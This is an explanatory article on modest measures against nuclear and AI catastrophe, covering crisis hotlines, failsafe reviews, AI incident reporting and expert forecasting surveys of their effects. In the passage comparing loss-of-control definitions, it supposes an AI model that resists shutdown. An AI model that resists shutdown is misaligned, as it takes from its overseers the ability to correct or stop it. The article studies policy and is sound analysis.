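# Modest policy measures for reducing nuclear and AI catastrophic risk, and why risk analysts favour them

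## What counts as a modest measure

Modest measures against nuclear and AI catastrophe are limited changes to institutions, procedures or information flows that leave the weapons or the technology in place. Examples include a tested telephone link between two capitals and a law requiring AI companies to tell the authorities when their systems have caused serious harm. More sweeping proposals would abolish nuclear weapons or halt work on more powerful AI.

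Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only the United States has used them in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Advanced AI is much newer, and private companies build most of it. Worry about AI catastrophe centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In both fields the worst outcome has never happened, so people trying to prevent it have no past cases to learn from.

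### Risk and catastrophe

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and applies it to AI. *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, in the online publication The Latecomer, gives the example that a 10% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of losing $20 both come to an expected loss of $10. Governments grade dangers in much the same way. In its *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government rates a future pandemic as catastrophic in impact with a likelihood of 5–25%, and a national power outage as catastrophic but unlikely.

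*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons causing at least 10 million deaths. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people, so a single detonation on that scale would fall far short of that threshold. AI catastrophe has no agreed equivalent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes catastrophic AI risks as ones whose major consequences are "widespread and difficult to reverse". That definition is reasonable, but predictions based on it are harder to score than predictions of a death toll, which makes estimates for AI measures harder to check.

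Analysts describe the effect of a measure with two numbers. Relative risk is the probability of catastrophe with the measure divided by the probability without it. Absolute risk reduction is the fall in that probability, in percentage points. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of nuclear catastrophe over some period from 4% to 3%. The relative risk is 0.75, meaning the risk falls by a quarter, and the absolute risk reduction is one percentage point. If a catastrophe means at least 10 million deaths, that reduction saves at least 100,000 lives in expectation.

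*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) treats existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness in human systems that lets it do damage, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. Abolition targets the hazard, while a modest measure leaves the hazard roughly unchanged and repairs a weakness in the arrangements around it.

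### How a catastrophe could begin

Different measures help against deliberate, inadvertent and accidental nuclear detonations. Williams and colleagues take their definitions of these from earlier work by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. In a deliberate detonation, leaders attack with an accurate picture of the situation. In an inadvertent one, they wrongly believe they are under attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. In an accidental one, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without direction from leaders.

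Some cases do not fit neatly into that scheme. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), by a committee of the US National Academies, has a separate class for unauthorised war, in which a subordinate decides to use nuclear weapons without the leadership's direction. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, also separates unauthorised use from accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, unauthorised use, accident and misunderstanding were hard to tell apart. As Wan recounts in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, the US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Soviet crews did not fully understand the signal, and the Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One Soviet captain ordered his crew to assemble theirs.

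Most modest nuclear measures address mistakes and accidents of this sort. Many concern nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn of nuclear attack and to order and carry out its own launches. These measures can do little about a leader who sees the situation clearly and decides to strike, except where talking beforehand changes the decision.

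For AI, the corresponding division is between misuse, accident and loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using a system to cause harm intentionally, as when an attacker uses a model to break into a computer network. It defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, but there is a good reason to separate it. People ordinarily respond to a malfunction by switching the system off and fixing it, which they may no longer be able to do once they have lost control.

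Definitions of loss of control differ in a way that matters for writing rules. Bengio and colleagues require that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that resisted shutdown twice and then stopped might well meet the European definition, but it would not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter one. A reporting duty based on the stricter definition would apply only when reports were no longer much use.

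### Four tests

No treaty or standard sets an upper limit on what counts as a "modest" measure. The nearest term in diplomacy is nuclear risk reduction, and states disagree about what it covers. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sorted a decade of official proposals into eight categories, from stockpile cuts to public education. Some states include nuclear-weapon-free zones, while others mean a narrow set of tools within arms control. Wan treats the field as a spectrum that extends to complete disarmament. Modest measures occupy a smaller part of that spectrum and must meet four conditions.

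A modest measure leaves the weapons or the technology in place. Abolition therefore doesn't count, and neither does an AI moratorium, even a temporary one, because it stops the development of more capable models while it lasts. Some risk always remains under modest measures, since, as Opatowski writes, only the elimination of nuclear weapons would eliminate nuclear risk. Rostker (2024), in *Risk reduction can help prevent nuclear crises. Here's how*, treats risk reduction as separate from treaty-based arms control, while Wan thinks people separate the two too often, since the Cold War treaties came to be mainly about lowering the risk of surprise attack. Here, the inspections that verify a treaty's cut in warheads count as a modest measure, but the cut itself does not.

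A modest measure works through institutions that already exist. For example, the US Congress used the annual defence authorisation act for 2022 to make the Secretary of Defense charter an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit that worked with Congress on the mandate, reports in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. The review required a clause in a bill that Congress passes every year and a department with the authority to carry it out. Giving legal powers to an AI testing body that already has staff and a building meets this criterion more clearly than founding a new one.

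A modest measure costs little compared with the programme it governs. A secure line and the officers who answer it cost a small fraction of what a missile force does. In AI, Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and a public testing institute's budget is tiny by comparison. Modest measures can also have drawbacks unrelated to money. An inspection may expose military secrets, and a test before release may delay a product. Officials and companies usually argue about these drawbacks.

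Finally, a government can reverse a modest measure, which is particularly useful when evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench a rule that does not work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. Acting early is less risky if the rule is easy to withdraw. But reversibility also lets a government withdraw when relations worsen. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and stopped exchanging data on stockpiles under it. Russia did continue to announce its long-range missile launches, the least demanding part of the arrangement.

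De-alerting, or taking missiles off readiness for quick launch, arguably passes all four tests, yet few nuclear commanders would call it a limited change. The measures in the table are less contentious because they alter what governments and companies know, check and tell each other without changing how a state would fight.

### The measures

In the table, a crisis communications network is a set of secure links, tested in advance, that lets leaders of nuclear-armed states talk one-to-one or in groups. In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its nuclear weapons could be launched or detonated through accident, error or false alarm, and plans how to fix the problems it finds. Verification means using inspections, measurements or data exchanges to check that a party does what it has promised.

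An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced models and develops ways to measure them. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event that has already led to consequences such as injury or property loss, so a reporting duty with that wording would not cover near misses. An external audit is an outside body's examination of a developer's safety practices or models.

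| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | | |
| Crisis lines and networks | Leaders misread each other's moves, or cannot reach each other in time | Leaders and armed forces of two or more nuclear-armed states |
| Failsafe reviews | A false alarm, technical fault or unauthorised act inside one state's own forces | One government, alone |
| Inspections and data exchange, including notice of missile launches | Hidden breaches of a limit; a test or exercise that looks like an attack | The parties to an agreement, with their inspectors and notification centres |
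| **AI** | | |
| Incident channel between states | One state takes another's AI accident for an attack, or hears of a spreading failure too late | Two or more governments |
| Safety-institute mandate | No public body has the power to test a dangerous model before release | A legislature or minister; developers, who must give access |
| Incident reports | A second developer repeats a failure that the first kept quiet | A legislature or regulator; developers and large users, who file the reports |
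| External audits | A developer's account of its own safety is wrong or incomplete | A regulator or the developer; an independent auditor |
| Checks on computing power | A company or state secretly trains a model larger than it promised | Governments, chip makers and data-centre operators |

The last column gives a good indication of how hard each measure is to adopt. A crisis line is useless unless the other side agrees to answer it. A state can run a failsafe review without any agreement, treaty or verification, which the Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* presents as the main advantage. On the AI side, one legislature can order reports, audits and testing for the companies within its jurisdiction, but an incident channel needs a second government.

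Any of these measures can lose part of its value if the party that adopts it, or a rival, responds by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. For example, a president who trusts the crisis line may push a confrontation further than before.

### Why such measures are dull

Much of the work is clerical, such as passing messages between governments. The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre for this purpose, set up under a 1987 agreement. According to figures that Opatowski cites, the American centre processed about 24,000 notifications and 44 comprehensive data exchanges under New START. The safeguards inside a nuclear force are just as plain. Examples in NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* include a physical switch that prevents detonation even if other safety steps fail, and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon.

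When modest measures work, their success is hard to see. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, and when the system works, a radar crew is not surprised by a launch. Near misses are also hard to count, because the people who compile lists of them disagree about what a close call is. Williams and colleagues collected several of these lists. The Future of Life Institute has 24 close calls between 1956 and 2016, while the analyst Bruno Tertrais found only three cases from 1945 to 2017 in which anyone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. A hotline's defenders therefore cannot simply point to the wars it prevented. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that looked into hotlines as a cause for donors, found the reasoning behind them clear and their effect highly uncertain.

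Few voters seem to ask for these measures either, although direct evidence on this is thin. People do fear nuclear war. In online polls that Williams and colleagues cite, the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The two figures come from different pollsters, which may account for some of the rise. The question was also about the likelihood of war, not about measures to prevent it. People can fear nuclear war without having heard of a failsafe review, and a politician who funds one has nothing visible to show voters.

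Similar gaps exist in AI policy. The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess 24 countries. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is probably partly because the field is new, but announcing an institute is also easier than keeping a reporting system running.

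## Estimating how much a measure reduces risk

Nuclear weapons have never killed 10 million people, but that record is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, teams tried to estimate a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. The most common answer was zero, because the tournament set its threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer. Other forecasters counted every hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of which events to count could change the final probability tenfold or more.

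Some forecasters used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have not happened yet. After n years without an event, the upper 95% confidence bound on its annual probability is roughly 3/n. For 77 years, that is 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 57% over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045. The historical record alone is therefore consistent with almost any probability from near zero to more than 50% over that period. It is even less useful for estimating how much a particular measure would change the probability, which is what policymakers need to know. The most direct estimates available of that change come from asking informed people.

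### The 2024 survey

The largest such exercise on nuclear policy is the survey by Williams and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with Open Nuclear Network. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, and 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first round. To avoid a panel of like-minded people, the researchers asked specialists to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. The median respondent spent nine hours on the two rounds and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, so the answers are more considered than those in an opinion poll.

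In the first round, from March to May 2024, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%. Estimates varied widely. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. People with low estimates put more trust in deterrence, and some argued that killing 10 million people would require an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

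Respondents in the same round also said how their forecast would change if they knew a given event would happen by 2030. The median respondent in each group thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the risk. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply it by 2.3, and gave that invasion a 25% chance. No policy in the survey had a predicted effect of that size in the other direction.

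Several events that diplomats and campaigners care about made no difference to the median forecast, including summits between adversaries and an American commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. Some respondents expected the no-first-use commitment to lower the risk and a smaller number expected an increase, but most expected no effect.

The second round, from June to August 2024, dealt with policies, and 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters completed it. The researchers told respondents to count only what a policy would cause. If the United States and Russia signed an arms control treaty, for example, respondents could lower their risk estimate because there would be fewer weapons to fire, but not because the signing showed that relations had improved. The first round had no such instruction, so its respondents could treat a summit as a sign of better relations, yet the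 median forecast still did not move.

All respondents judged six general policies. A crisis communications network and failsafe reviews would each involve every nuclear-armed state. Under the AI policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and would stop using high-risk models there. Every nuclear-armed state would ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions. The five permanent members, India and Pakistan would sign a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, ending production of plutonium and enriched uranium for warheads. The American president would lose sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

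Each cell in the table gives the median expert's answer, then the median superforecaster's. The last column assumes that a non-profit team receives $500 million to get the policy adopted.

| Policy | Relative risk | Absolute risk reduction, in percentage points | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.1 | 15% / 10% | 25% / 18% |
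| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 15% / 7% | 30% / 10% |
| Limits on AI in command and control | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.5 / 0.04 | 20% / 9% | 30% / 12% |
| End of the president's sole authority | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 10% / 4% | 20% / 5% |
| Test ban ratified | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 6.5% / 5% | 10% / 7% |
| Fissile material treaty signed | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 5% / 5% | 6.5% / 9% |
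| All six together | 0.50 / 0.58 | 2 / 0.3 | – | – |

The crisis network and the failsafe reviews scored higher than the two treaties on both effect and chance of adoption. When respondents ranked the policies by where they would like the $500 million to go, 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters put the network in their top three, while 61% of experts and 62% of superforecasters included failsafe reviews.

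Most respondents also agreed about the direction of the effect. Among experts, 89% thought the network would lower the risk, 11% thought it would do nothing, and none thought it would increase the risk. Respondents were more divided over removing the president's sole authority, and about one in ten expected this to make catastrophe more likely, by slowing the American response in a crisis or weakening deterrence.

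Smaller groups of experts judged policies for particular pairs of adversaries. Ten of them considered a regular, high-level nuclear dialogue between the United States and China. Their median estimate was a 25% cut in risk, with a 45% chance of adoption, by far the highest chance of any policy mentioned here. These experts expected more from a regular dialogue than the wider group did from a single summit, though ten people is a very small sample. Another 25 experts judged a successor to New START, and their median estimate was a 20% cut in risk, with a 20% chance of adoption.

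### What $500 million might buy

The table gives enough information to roughly estimate a grant's value. The estimate is the increase in the chance of adoption due to the grant, multiplied by the absolute risk reduction if the measure is adopted.

For the crisis network, the experts' figures give a rise from 15% to 25%, or 10 percentage points. Multiplying this by a reduction of 0.85 points gives a 0.085-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe by 2045. The superforecasters' figures are a rise of 8 points and a reduction of 0.1 points, which give a 0.008-point reduction. If a catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, the grant would save at least 8,500 lives in expectation on the experts' figures and at least 800 on the superforecasters'.

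Most of that tenfold gap comes from the two groups' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, which differ by a factor of five. Their estimates of the proportion of the risk a hotline network would remove differ by less than a factor of two.

The experts differ even more among themselves. The middle half of their estimates of the network's absolute risk reduction range from 0.02 to 4.4 points. If the grant raises the chance of adoption by the same 10 points, its expected reduction is between 0.002 and 0.44 points. The 10-point rise is also doubtful. Williams and colleagues calculated the factor by which each expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption. The median was 1.4, which would raise a 15% chance to only 21% and reduce the grant's expected effect to about 0.05 points.

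The calculation also treats the chance of adoption and the size of the effect as unrelated. They are probably related, because a world in which all nine nuclear-armed states agree to join one network is likely to be calmer, with less risk for the network to remove. That would make 0.085 too high. On the other hand, the survey counted only a network that included every nuclear-armed state, so funding that brought in six of the nine would count as a failure here, although it might do a lot of good.

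Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They asked about a single threshold of 10 million deaths, and a large nuclear war could kill many times that number. Much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war probably comes from preventing these rarer, larger wars. The number of lives saved in the example is therefore a minimum, and the example is more useful for comparing nuclear measures with each other than for comparing them with other measures, such as malaria nets.

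### Whether the effects add up

A government that adopts several measures will want to know their combined effect. If each measure removed its own share of the risk the others left, their relative risks would multiply. The experts' six figures multiply to about 0.35, so the full set would remove about 65% of the risk. When asked directly about the full set, the median expert gave a relative risk of 0.5, a 50% reduction.

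That gap suggests that the measures overlap, which is plausible. A crisis network, a failsafe review and limits on AI in command and control could each stop a false alarm from starting a war, and if one of them does, the others have no further effect in that case.

The superforecasters, by contrast, seem to expect the policies to reduce risk more together than their separate effects would imply. Their six relative risks multiply to about 0.64, but their median for the full set was 0.58. One policy could strengthen another, for example if a review turned up a danger that two governments then discussed over the network. More likely, though, part of the discrepancy in both groups arises because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

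Suppose three respondents assess three policies. Each believes that one policy would halve the risk and the other two would do nothing, but each picks a different policy. For every policy, two of the three answers are 1 (no effect), so the median is 1 and the medians multiply to 1. Yet all three respondents expect the full set to halve the risk. If each respondent instead believes that two of the policies would each halve the risk, and each dismisses a different one, every median is 0.5 and the medians multiply to 0.125, although each person's own answers multiply to 0.25. The difference between 0.125 and 0.25 makes the policies look as if they overlap, even though no respondent thinks they do.

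The same effect explains why the table gives the experts' median reduction for the crisis network as 0.85 points, when a quarter of their 5% baseline is 1.25. The respondent with the median baseline is usually not the one with the median relative risk. A proper test for overlap would multiply each respondent's six answers and compare the result with that respondent's own estimate for the full set.

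### Weaknesses of the survey

The researchers chose the policies partly for how practical they were and how likely to be adopted. The list cannot show that modest measures are better than ambitious ones, because it leaves out most of the ambitious ones. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the list leaned towards limiting nuclear forces. Some experts think that stronger arsenals would deter war better, and the survey included few policies they would favour.

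Most respondents lived in the United States or western Europe, although Pakistan was the second most common country of birth among the experts. Very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was available only in English. This is a serious gap for a measure like the crisis network, which depends on whether leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang would answer a call. Academics and think-tank staff also far outnumbered people with government experience. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect smaller reductions in risk from the policies, which is at least a reason not to adjust the estimates upward.

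A relative risk of 0.75 in this survey comes from respondents imagining two versions of the next twenty years and comparing them, whereas in a drug trial it would come from comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. Superforecasters have shown skill, but Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for it comes from questions that resolve within one to six months.

Longer forecasts are hard to score even after the date has passed. In the 2005 Lugar Survey, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but even if 20% was exactly right, there would be no attack four times in five, so we can learn very little from the result about how good the experts were.

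As a partial substitute, the researchers asked respondents to predict each other's answers, since people who do this well sometimes turn out to be better forecasters. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the expert median for nuclear catastrophe had a median forecast of 25%, far above the rest. Skill at predicting others' answers did not correlate significantly with estimates of how well the policies would work, so it gives no reason to adjust those estimates up or down.

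### Disagreement about escalation

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested whether a specific crisis is easier to forecast than the next two decades, using 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. Its researchers held three workshops in 2024, on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate through five further steps: 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

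The participants' estimates of the chance that one of the China crises would escalate to all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis broke out every second, the average wait for such a war would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the current age of the universe by another's.

Some of this spread comes from multiplying small numbers. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1% produces 1 in 10 billion. The researchers concede that differences between the very smallest estimates probably mean nothing, but they attribute most of the spread to real disagreement about how escalation works. A typical participant's figures implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war, if it happened, would follow one particular escalation route. But participants disagreed about which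 route was most likely, choosing at least five different ones for each crisis.

Workshop participants agreed more on which steps matter. The researchers calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if a policy made each step 1% less likely, and the rankings were similar across the three workshops. The steps near the top offered the largest gains, but participants often struggled to name practical measures that would help there. Preventing an early nuclear alert looked more feasible. The 2024 survey shows a similar pattern. The middle half of its experts gave relative risks for the crisis network from 0.49 to 0.90, less than a factor of two apart, while their absolute reductions differed by a factor of more than 200. Relative risk is the more reliable number, and a ranking of measures based on it deserves more trust than any claim about lives saved.

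The workshops also give a reason for caution about that ranking. Participants at all three recommended hotlines, but the Carnegie Endowment's researchers noticed that participants' recommendations bore little relation to the probabilities they had just written down. The researchers suspected that people were proposing what they would have proposed anyway. Similarly, experts in the 2024 survey who already liked hotlines may have chosen a number to match.

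### The case against risk analysis

Pelopidas and Egeland (2024) argue in *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (International Affairs) that risk is the wrong basis for nuclear diplomacy. They make the same argument for general readers in *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* on OUPblog.

One of their objections is that the necessary knowledge does not exist. Nuclear decisions are secret and often turn on chance, and a single mistake by an analyst could be disastrous. They also think risk analysis makes people overconfident by encouraging them to see a tangle of machines and politics as manageable. They examine the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, in detail, and argue that leading figures of the risk-reduction school have consistently underestimated the chance of disaster.

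Their remaining objection is that people can justify any policy as risk reduction. Governments and analysts have used this argument to support deep cuts in stockpiles, but also new weapons and a return to explosive testing. As long as nobody can measure the risk, analysis cannot settle who is right. In addition, nuclear threats deter partly by creating some danger that events will get out of control, so a state that relies on them has a reason to keep some of the risk.

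Pelopidas and Egeland accept that modest measures such as hotlines and electronic locks on warheads can be worthwhile and may well lower the risk. They think supporters should argue for these measures from stated moral commitments or a general ethic of restraint, without using probabilities.

The usual reply is that policymakers rely on probabilities anyway. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) summarises a panel at which forecasters argued that their work only makes explicit the predictions policymakers already make. Suppose a government could spend $500 million on a crisis network or on hospitals that would save 5,000 lives. If it chooses the network in order to save lives, it is assuming, even if it never writes down a number, that the money will reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by at least 0.05 percentage points. The experts' estimate of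 0.085 points supports that choice, but the superforecasters' estimate of 0.008 does not.

Leaders also reason this way. According to the Carnegie Endowment's study, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, attributed American reluctance to send long-range weapons to Ukraine partly to the possibility that doing so would raise the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 15%. Describing a probability in words can be worse than giving a rough number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and described it to President Kennedy as a "fair chance". As Williams and colleagues recount, Kennedy reportedly took that to mean the odds were good.

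This is a good answer to the claim that no one should estimate what no one can know, but a weaker answer to the worry about overconfidence. A median of 5% looks much more certain on a briefing slide than the individual estimates behind it, and a busy minister will remember the 5%. A range would help if policymakers read it, and the Carnegie researchers recommend that intelligence agencies attach one to every such figure, perhaps simply by showing the individual estimates.

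The charge that risk can justify anything applies to some policies much more than others. Respondents to the 2024 survey disagreed about whether no-first-use, or an end to the president's sole authority, would raise or lower the danger, and Pelopidas and Egeland seem right that risk analysis cannot settle such questions. Almost all respondents agreed that a crisis network or a failsafe review would lower the danger, so estimates are needed only for the size of the effect. This agreement may be the survey's strongest support for modest measures, since it does not depend on anyone's baseline. An ethic of restraint would recommend both the network and the reviews, but it would not help a donor with $500 million divide the money between them.

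### Surveys on AI policies

Estimates for AI measures are less developed. In a 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked experts how strongly they agreed that AI companies should adopt various safety practices, but not how much each practice would reduce risk. Experts can agree with a practice even if it would achieve little.

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), does give numerical estimates of harm with and without new safeguards. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030, and each expert rated only the kinds within their own field. They rated each kind twice, once assuming that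 governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

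The relative risks in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it. They are close to the 0.5 that nuclear experts gave for all six policies together, but the similarity may not mean much. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, so one expert may have pictured mandatory testing while another pictured a voluntary code. They also did not ask which mitigations would work, so their results don't help a legislator choose between incident reports and external audits.

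The probabilities also need careful interpretation. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. A very bad year of cybercrime might qualify on financial losses alone. Earlier forecasting tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers.

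That concern has some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to read it, but in both cases a survey's results depend on which experts are invited.

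The closest AI counterpart to the nuclear survey is about biology, and it does name its safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the baseline probability at 0.3%, and the probability if AI allowed half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus at 1.25%.

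The researchers then asked the experts to assume two safeguards. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%, a relative risk of about 0.32. That is a bigger proportional cut than nuclear experts expected from all six nuclear measures combined. It may overstate the benefit, since respondents had to assume that the safeguards were in force, and a company selling DNA in a country without the screening rule could still undo some of the benefit.

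The same experts badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most of them thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This error matters less for their risk estimates, because the survey asked what would follow if models reached that level, and that question still applies when they reach it early. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.5%, five times the baseline, so plans that assumed the baseline risk until 2030 were out of date within months.

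Unlike their nuclear counterparts, AI researchers can run experiments on parts of the problem. In 2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. Because they saw both together, some of the convergence may have been deference to the group. But the trial gave them a measured result to argue about, and nobody has an equivalent for a nuclear hotline.

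## Choosing among measures, and why unglamorous ones score well

In the 2024 survey, nuclear experts and superforecasters expected a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews to each reduce nuclear risk more than either of two treaties that diplomats have wanted for decades. Neither the network nor the reviews would remove any warheads, but there are several arguments for preferring them, some much stronger than others.

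### Little downside

A measure meant to prevent nuclear war can make it more likely. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, no respondents thought that a crisis network or failsafe reviews would raise the risk, but 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the American president's sole launch authority would.

This agreement is valuable because the odds are so uncertain. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a quarter and a 40% chance of raising it by a quarter. On average, it cuts the risk by 5%. If the chances are even, it has no effect on average, and if the odds are reversed, it raises the risk by 5%. A cheap measure that either helps or does nothing is worth trying under any of these odds.

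A measure has to reduce the risk as well as avoid raising it. No respondent expected the test ban or the fissile material treaty to raise the risk either, but about 40% of experts thought each treaty would make no difference, compared with 11% for the crisis network.

Officials in the Obama administration used a similar test. Roberts (2020), in *On Adapting Nuclear Deterrence to Reduce Nuclear Risk*, recalls that they asked whether a proposal would materially reduce a real risk, whether it might have unintended effects that increased risk, and what the net effect would be. They rejected further de-alerting because most of them doubted that accidental or unauthorised launch was a significant danger, and they feared that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. They rejected a no-first-use pledge because it might embolden an aggressor to attack an American ally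 by non-nuclear means. They kept land-based missiles partly because an enemy hoping to disarm the United States would have to destroy more than 400 targets.

The administration rejected de-alerting and concentrated on a more modest measure, helping the president prepare for and make launch decisions. But the test favours existing arrangements if officials apply it only to proposed changes, since keeping missiles on alert also has unintended effects.

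### Risk compensation

Even a measure that looks harmless can lose its value if leaders respond by taking more risks. Matthew Gentzel, who co-leads the nuclear weapons policy programme at Longview Philanthropy, makes this argument in an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Besides avoiding nuclear war, leaders want things such as territory or influence, and fear of war restrains them. Making a confrontation safer can therefore make it more attractive. In The Latecomer, Gentzel and Matthew Southey compare this to the introduction of American football helmets, which may at first have increased fatal injuries because coaches trained players to hit with their heads.

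*Modelling risk responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a state's decision whether to act as a trade-off between the benefit of a goal and the expected harm from nuclear war. The Soviet Union, for example, badly wanted West Berlin but did not take it because the risk of war was too high. A state acts when B > p × H, where B is the benefit, p is the chance that acting leads to nuclear war, and H is the harm from that war. Lowering either p or H makes some gambles worthwhile that were not before.

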